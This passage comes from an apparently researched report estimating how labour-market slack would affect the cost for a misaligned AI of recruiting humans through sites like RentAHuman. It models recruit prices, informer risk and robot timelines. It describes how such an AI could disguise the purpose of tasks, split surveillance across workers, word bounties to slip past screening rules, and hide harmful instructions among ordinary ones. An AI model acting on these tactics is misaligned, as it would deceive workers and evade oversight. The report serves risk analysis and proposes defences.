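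Some of the abusive bounties attracted many applicants. One that offered $15 for creating accounts received 87 applications, and the request for help with passcodes received 79, compared with a median of 29 for all bounties. About 10% of views of the first bounty led to an application, roughly twice the site average. But another account-creation bounty received only eight applications, and the paper's examples may be more popular than most abusive bounties. Some applicants may not have realized that the work was improper.

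These numbers suggest that moral reluctance adds little to the price of minor online fraud, at least among people who use the site. They are very weak evidence about arson or violence, where the harm is obvious and the penalties are much heavier.

### Do people sign up because they need money?

The number of profiles grew too fast at first for unemployment to explain it. Becher reports that 130 people had signed up by the first morning, 1,000 by the next day, and another 145,000 a day later. The labor market cannot have changed much in three days, but news of the site spread quickly. Growth later slowed almost to a halt. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives a total of 776,000 in July, and by early December it had risen by only about 11,000.

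Many people probably created profiles out of curiosity. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary joined "mostly out of curiosity", and Rogers joined to write an article. But news coverage may also have drawn people who need money. A designer in *There was a request for sex, but that's not my field* signed up hoping to earn some, with poor prospects. These few stories are not enough to establish which motive is more common.

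Few people seem to have spent money to improve their chances of being hired. The company claimed $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue and 500,000 users after two weeks, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*. If all of that revenue came from $9.99 subscriptions, about 2,000 people, or 0.4% of users, had one. Most users could have signed up out of curiosity, or they could have been too short of money to risk $10 on an unproven site.

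Applications are better evidence that people want work than profiles are, because applying takes some effort. But one person can apply for many bounties, and applicants don't report whether they have a job. Someone with a steady salary may apply for a $25 errand because it sounds fun. The median of 29 applications could therefore reflect a large effect of labor market slack or none at all.

Some people with few other ways to earn money cannot use the site. When the JURIST lawyer registered from Iran, the site displayed a message that bounties were not available there. He adds that workers in countries cut off from international banking may not be able to collect their pay. A slump in such a country would add few people whom an agent could hire through RentAHuman.

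An agent could also hire far fewer people in any one place than the worldwide total suggests. If the 787,000 profiles were spread evenly across the world's population, there would be about one for every 10,000 people, or five in a town of 50,000. Some of those five would have joined as a joke or stopped checking their messages. Because the profiles are spread unevenly, a large city may have hundreds while a small town has none, and a few local layoffs would make a much bigger difference to an agent hiring in the town.

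### Screening the bounties

Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of moderation in the site's first three weeks. They wrote seven simple rules to see whether basic screening could have caught the abuse:

| What the rule looks for | Bounties flagged |
|---|---|
| Many places at a low price | 35 |
| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 |
| Requests to create accounts | 8 |
| Paid social media follows | 5 |
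| Shared login details | 4 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 |

The rules flagged 52 different bounties, some under more than one rule. The paper counts 51 of them as abusive and one as a false alarm.

The rules would probably do worse on new bounties, because Mehta and Deshkumar tested them on the same 303 bounties they had studied to write the rules. They also added two borderline bounties to the abusive group after the rules had flagged them, and did not count obvious tests or spam as false alarms. They acknowledge that a careful client could word a bounty to avoid the rules, which they describe as a minimum.

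None of the rules covers surveillance or tasks at a particular address, the kinds of job for which an AI without a body most needs people. The paper reports that every abusive bounty triggered at least one rule, but it is hard to see which one the delivery in Barcelona would have triggered. A rule strict enough to catch it might also block couriers and ordinary photography.

A more basic problem is that screening bounties one at a time could miss a harmful job split among several workers. The JURIST commentary warns that an agent could divide the tracking of a person into small observations, none of which would look suspicious alone. To detect this, the site would have to compare all the bounties posted by one account or paid for from one source. Such a comparison would resemble RUSI's proposal for tracing payments to saboteurs, but it would fail if the client spread the work over several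 sites.

### Telling workers who is hiring

Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to show whether each bounty came through MCP, the API or the website, and to label AI clients accurately. The site can easily show the channel, which its servers record, but its operators cannot easily verify the labels because they do not know whether a person is directing the agent.

Nobody has tested how workers would respond to such labels. Some might refuse to work for an AI or ask for more money, while others might apply because they liked the idea. Most people on a site that advertises jobs from AI agents have presumably already accepted that they might work for one. A label would also leave out the task's purpose, which matters more for judging whether the task is harmful. The person who walked in circles in Porto would have learned nothing more about the reason for the task from a correct label.

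Linking every agent to an identified person would help more. RentAHuman could stop letting agents register themselves and require that person to approve risky tasks, such as those with many openings or an unusual price. Mehta and Deshkumar propose this kind of approval and limits on how fast an account can post. They also suggest building the same check into the software that connects agents to outside tools, so that agents couldn't avoid it by switching marketplaces. These measures would make it harder for an agent to hire people without its owner noticing, unless it could use a stolen identity or find someone to approve its requests. They would not stop a criminal who approves his own agent's requests.

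### Gaps in labor law

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a worker cannot sue it for unpaid wages. The JURIST commentary asks whether the contract is with the developer, the account owner or the site. If a known company connected the agent, a court would probably hold the company responsible, much as it would for an order placed by the company's purchasing software. The case is harder if nobody can identify the agent's owner, and the escrow payment may then be the only money the worker can recover. An unidentified owner is also a problem in criminal law, because Krook argues that liability often depends on what the owner and the worker knew.

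It is also unclear whether these workers have employment rights. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their routes and fares. According to a JURIST commentary, courts in Amsterdam and France have more recently ruled the other way for similar drivers. The commentary argues that people on RentAHuman could have an even stronger claim than Uber drivers, because an algorithm can specify every detail of a task. But someone who works for a client once, for ten minutes, has a much looser relationship with that client than a driver has with an app they use every day.

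A right to the minimum wage would stop unemployment from pushing pay for lawful errands below that wage. Once pay had fallen that far, more unemployment would bring clients more applicants without making the work cheaper. For short errands, however, the limit might rarely matter. Even if the job in Porto had taken half an hour including the journey, €9 would have come to €18 an hour, more than the minimum wage anywhere in the EU.

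## The cases compared, with a worked estimate of what slack changes

The last column of this table gives the effect of unemployment or a change in income on crime, violence or willingness to work, where researchers have measured it.

| Case | Principal | Task | Pay | What recruits knew | Did anyone measure slack? | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test, 2023 | AI agent run by safety testers | Solving a CAPTCHA | Fee for an odd job | Not that the client was an AI | No | None measured |
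| Luna's shop, San Francisco | AI agent backed by a company | Shop work | Guaranteed wages | The work was lawful | No | None measured |
| Laid-off workers in Brazil, Medellín and Washington State | Usually nobody | Theft, robbery, drug dealing and other crimes | Whatever the crime brought in | They were breaking the law | Yes, individual job loss | More prosecutions or arrests: up 23% in Brazil and 47% in Medellín |
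| Young men in Medellín | Street gangs | Gang-linked crime | Above the minimum wage | They were breaking the law | Partly: a rule made formal jobs less attractive | A third to a half more arrests for violent gang-linked crime |
| Former fighters in Liberia | Former commanders | Fighting abroad | $500 to $1,500 offered | They would be fighting | Indirectly: a program improved lawful work | Share willing to go for $1,000 fell from 8% to about 5% |
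| Colombia's coffee areas | Guerrillas and paramilitaries | Fighting | From food and clothing to more than the minimum wage | They would be fighting | Yes, lower farm earnings | More attacks and deaths |
| Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines | Insurgents | Attacks | No data | They would be fighting | Yes, district unemployment | Fewer attacks where unemployment was higher |
| Saboteurs in Europe | Russian intelligence | Graffiti, filming, arson | Mostly hundreds to thousands of euros | Usually that it was a crime, often not who ordered it | No | None measured |
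| Freelancers in US counties | Ordinary clients | Online work | Market rates | The work was lawful | Yes, county unemployment | About 22% more active workers per percentage point |
| RentAHuman | People and some AI agents | Errands and online tasks | Median offer of $25 | The task, but not always its purpose or the client | No | None measured |

Nobody has measured slack in any case where the client was an AI or in Russia's recruitment of strangers online. Any estimate for a misaligned AI therefore has to assume that findings about job loss in other settings also apply to offers from strangers online.

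The studies of individuals found effects in the same direction. People whose lawful prospects got worse broke the law more often, and people whose prospects improved were less willing to fight. The studies of whole districts found conflicting effects, because a slump also changes what there is to steal and what the authorities can learn. The cases also differ in what recruits knew, which affects the price of a recruit far more than slack does.

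### A worked price for a serious crime

This example uses invented numbers to apply the reservation-price formula from the start of the report, p = w·t + q·C + m, to a single crime. The crime takes 10 hours, and lawful work pays $20 an hour. The recruit thinks there is a 30% chance of being caught, which would cost $130,000. Of this, $80,000 is lost earnings (4,000 hours of work) and $50,000 covers fines, lost liberty and everything else. Overcoming the recruit's scruples takes another $5,000.

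| Part of the price | At normal wages | If wages halve | If the purpose is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | $200 | $100 | $200 |
| Risk of losing earnings | $24,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Risk of other losses | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Moral reluctance | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$44,200** | **$32,100** | **$200** |

Halving wages lowers the price of recruiting someone by 27%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the person having less future income to lose if convicted, so someone who expects to return to their old wage within a few months would ask for only $100 less.

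If lawful work became worthless for good, the price would still be $20,000. With wages unchanged, convincing the recruit that the chance of being caught is 10% instead of 30% would lower the price more, from $44,200 to $18,200. With wages halved, the price returns to $44,200 if the recruit thinks the chance is about 43%.

Hardship may also weaken scruples, as the Brazilian evidence on benefits suggests. If m halved along with wages, the price would fall by 33% instead of 27%.

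Hiding the purpose of the task has a much larger effect, lowering the price by more than 99%, to $200. A slump that halved wages would then save only another $100, so an AI that can disguise a task gains little from unemployment.

### What saboteurs' pay implies

Real saboteurs are paid far less than $32,100, often only a few hundred euros. Telegram channels in a Russian-backed network offered £2,500 for burning a British police vehicle and £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques, according to ICCT.

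If the worked price is roughly right for an ordinary person, hardly any ordinary people would accept these offers. Those who do accept must differ in how they see the risk, what they have to lose or how much they mind the harm. For example, a recruit might see only a 5% chance of being caught, expect to lose $16,000, and have no scruples. His price would be

$200 + 0.05 × $16,000 = $1,000

If half of the $16,000 is lost earnings, halving wages lowers his price to $700. The percentage saving is about the same as for the ordinary person, but the recruiter saves only $300.

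Recruits might also have accepted less than they were paid. Those who supported the Kremlin should have needed less persuading, yet they were often paid several thousand euros. ICCT thinks this is because they were prepared to carry out more sophisticated attacks. If so, pay depended more on the difficulty of the job than on how badly the recruit needed money.

A recruiter who can reach many people pays what the cheapest suitable person asks, so the average asking price hardly matters. A slump therefore matters mainly through its effect on how many suitable people would accept low pay.

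### How many more people would accept?

Suppose people's willingness to accept a particular offer follows a bell curve, and only those at least three standard deviations above the average would say yes. They make up 0.135% of the population. If a slump makes everyone 0.3 standard deviations more willing, the share rises to 0.35%, about 2.6 times as many people.

A shift of 0.3 roughly matches the worked example, where a 27% fall in price is a shift of 0.32 standard deviations if one standard deviation multiplies or divides the price by about 2.7. An offer three standard deviations below $44,200 would then be about $2,200, similar to what Russia's recruiters have promised for some arson attacks.

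The same shift has different effects depending on how rare willing people are to begin with:

| Distance from the average, in standard deviations | Share willing before | Share willing after | Increase | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 times | 83,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 times | 22,000 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.35% | 2.6 times | 2,100 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.011% | 3.4 times | 76 |

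Slack produces the largest percentage increase for the most extreme tasks, but adds the fewest people.

The figure of 2.6 is probably too high for a real slump, because a slump doesn't halve everyone's wages. If it halved wages for one adult in ten and left the rest unchanged, the share of all adults willing to accept would rise from 0.135% to about 0.156%, an increase of only 16%.

The shift may also be too large. The studies of individuals can be roughly converted to the same scale. The rise in prosecutions among laid-off men in Brazil corresponds to a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations, and the rise in first arrests in Medellín to about 0.12. The figure is about 0.24 for past offenders in Washington State. In Liberia, the program reduced willingness to fight for $1,000 by about 0.26. A shift of 0.1, which is more typical of ordinary workers, would increase the number of people willing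 to commit a serious crime by about 40%. Losing a whole occupation to AI could have a larger effect than these layoffs, since many of the laid-off workers could expect to find similar work again.

Slack matters most for plans that need many people who know they are doing harm. In a region with 200,000 adults, 0.135% is 270 people before the slump, and 0.35% is about 690 after it. A principal that needs one arsonist could find one in either case, but a principal that needs 500 knowing helpers could find them only after the slump.

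### Money, trust and detection

Hiring 500 people at $2,200 each would cost $1.1 million. A 27% discount during a slump would cut that to about $800,000, which would decide whether the plan went ahead only if the AI's budget fell between those two amounts. An AI with $50,000 could not afford the plan even at the lower price, and one with $10 million could afford it without the discount.

Trust is harder to gain. Andon Labs guarantees the wages of Luna's staff, so nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgment, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. A misaligned AI could not offer such a guarantee.

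Escrow on a marketplace such as RentAHuman can provide some of the missing trust. But about 92% of the tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar studied on the site could be done remotely, so the data provide little evidence about whether it can supply people for work in a particular place. Closing a marketplace might not stop the trade for long. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research showing that anonymous online markets reliably reappear after the police shut them down.

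The need to avoid detection limits large plans more than small ones. If 0.135% of people would accept before the slump, a principal that approaches people at random has to ask about 740 to find one recruit. If 0.35% would accept after it, the principal has to ask about 290. Suppose one in 100 people who refuse tells the police. Finding 500 recruits would then produce about 3,700 reports before the slump and 1,400 after it. Slack would cut reports by more than half, but the police would still have far more than they needed to notice the plan. An AI that targeted likely recruits or posted public advertisements would do better, though a public advertisement also leaves evidence.

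The authorities often fail to notice small plots, or notice them late, as Russia's campaign shows. ICCT and GLOBSEC first counted 110 incidents, then found another 29 from the same period, so the first count had missed at least a fifth of the incidents.

### Informers against an AI

Slack may make informants cheaper as well as recruits, as Berman and colleagues suggested for insurgencies. This could be a bigger problem for an AI than for an armed group. Someone who informs on a local gang may be betraying friends and risking revenge, but a worker who knows the client only through messages has less reason to be loyal and perhaps less to fear.

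However, an informer hired into one of the separate branches that Krook describes may know very little. A tip would then lead only to an account and a payment, and the police cannot arrest an AI. The tip would still be useful if it let the company running the model shut the agent down, or if the same account had hired other people.

Informers threaten large plans the most. If each of n helpers independently has a chance r of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is

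(1 − r)ⁿ

If each helper has a 2% chance of reporting the plan, a plan with 10 helpers stays secret 82% of the time and one with 100 helpers 13% of the time. If poverty and the offer of a reward raise that chance to 3%, these figures fall to 74% and 5%. With 500 helpers, secrecy is almost impossible in either case. The plans that gain the most from a larger pool of knowing recruits are therefore also the most exposed to informers.

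Large plans are still possible, because the police may ignore a report or stop only part of the plan. A slump could also encourage people to invent tips for the reward, which would waste investigators' time. Unwitting helpers would have little reason to report anything, which is another advantage of disguising the task.

### Would people displaced by AI work for one?

Many people who lose their jobs to AI might refuse to help an AI agent, and polls suggest that most Americans dislike the idea of working for one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults in March whether they would be willing to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Eighty percent said no, and 15% said yes.

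Among people with household incomes below $50,000, 20% were willing, compared with 11 to 13% in the higher income groups. This difference is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations on the bell curve used above. But people on low incomes are not necessarily unemployed. Age could also explain some of the gap, since 18 to 19% of people born after 1980 were willing, compared with 7 to 13% of older people.

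Only 11% of white-collar workers were willing to work for AI, compared with 16% of blue-collar workers. The people whose jobs are most exposed to AI may therefore be among the least willing to work for it. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes similar attitudes in an analysis of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor, in which senior managers wrote about AI most favorably and insurance claims adjusters were strikingly hostile. These attitudes might change after months without a job, but neither source tracked people who had lost one.

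Some evidence points the other way. In a survey reported by Cawley (2026), a third of workers believed that having an AI boss would make them more productive. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people worked under human or AI managers in an experiment using the video game Minecraft. Those with AI managers tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. But the participants had already agreed to take part, so the result is better evidence about how people behave once they have started a job than about whether they would accept it.

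Workers may also resist particular kinds of authority. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study in which workers pushed back when bots had the power to judge their work. A client that pays for one errand has less power over a worker than a manager does, so people who would refuse an AI boss might still collect a parcel for an AI.

The most relevant finding for harmful tasks is that employees were more likely to follow unethical instructions from a human supervisor than from an AI (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024, cited in the review *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, 2025). This suggests that m, the price of overcoming moral reluctance, is higher when people know that the request comes from an AI.

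Such reluctance could outweigh the effect of slack. If 80% of the people otherwise willing to commit a crime refused because the client was an AI, the share willing after the slump would drop from 0.35% to 0.07%, about half the share before the slump. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because people who would commit arson for money may object less to working for an AI than the average poll respondent does.

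Dislike of AI protects people only if they know who is hiring them, and workers on RentAHuman often cannot tell. A hidden client can also exploit people's hostility to something else. ICCT reports that Russian handlers offered money in a white supremacist channel for an attack on a house, falsely claiming that people of color lived there. An AI could similarly pretend to represent a cause its recruits supported, including opposition to AI.

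### Will capable robots arrive first?

If robots could do the physical work, a misaligned AI would not need to hire anyone. Robots are still far too scarce, although their numbers are growing quickly. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). They shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

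Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. In the first half of the year, more than 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting data. Another 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing, together about 4,000 robots worldwide. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were working. It also reports that Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

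Commercial plans for humanoid robots are still modest. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 of them in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In late 2026, an AI would still usually need a person to carry out a task in an ordinary street or building.

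This could change within a few years. Counterpoint expects robot shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, which would bring the number installed over two years to about 70,000. The total would reach 10 million in about four and a half years if it tripled every year, or in about seven if it doubled. Ten million robots would still be about one for every 800 people, and a misaligned AI would have to gain control of some of them.

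Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that software is the main thing holding robots back. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but someone had to program every movement. An AI that could do every remote job could also control robots, so the remaining delay would be in building enough of them. Binder thinks robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years of such an AI appearing.

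Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect AI to automate office work before physical work, because data on office work are easier to collect and software can be copied much faster than machinery can be built. In between, they expect AI systems to direct human workers. They think it would take years to make millions of humanoid robots even after someone develops a perfect one. Unemployment could make recruitment cheaper during this period if displaced office workers did not quickly find physical work.

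Displaced office workers might find physical work. Binder thinks a rush to build robots and automated factories could draw more people into factory work while it lasted. A laid-off analyst who could earn good money on a construction site would have a better alternative to working for a misaligned AI than the unemployment forecasts suggest. Davidson and Hadshar also think wages for physical work might rise, but they are less sure, because former office workers could easily double the number of people doing it. The effect on recruitment depends on whether demand for manual workers grows faster than supply, and on how many displaced people can do the work or move to where it is.

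People may also remain cheaper than robots for occasional errands. According to Binder, Unitree's child-sized G1 robot costs about $13,500, enough to pay for 450 errands at $30 each. An AI that needed only a few errands would have a reason to hire people even if the robot could do them all.

A misaligned AI that directs human workers could also use people without recruiting them. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI advises each of them in real time and coordinates large projects. A misaligned AI in that role could mix a harmful instruction in with ordinary ones, and the employer would pay for the work. Unemployment would not make these workers cheaper for the AI, but it could make them more afraid of losing their jobs and less willing to question a strange instruction.
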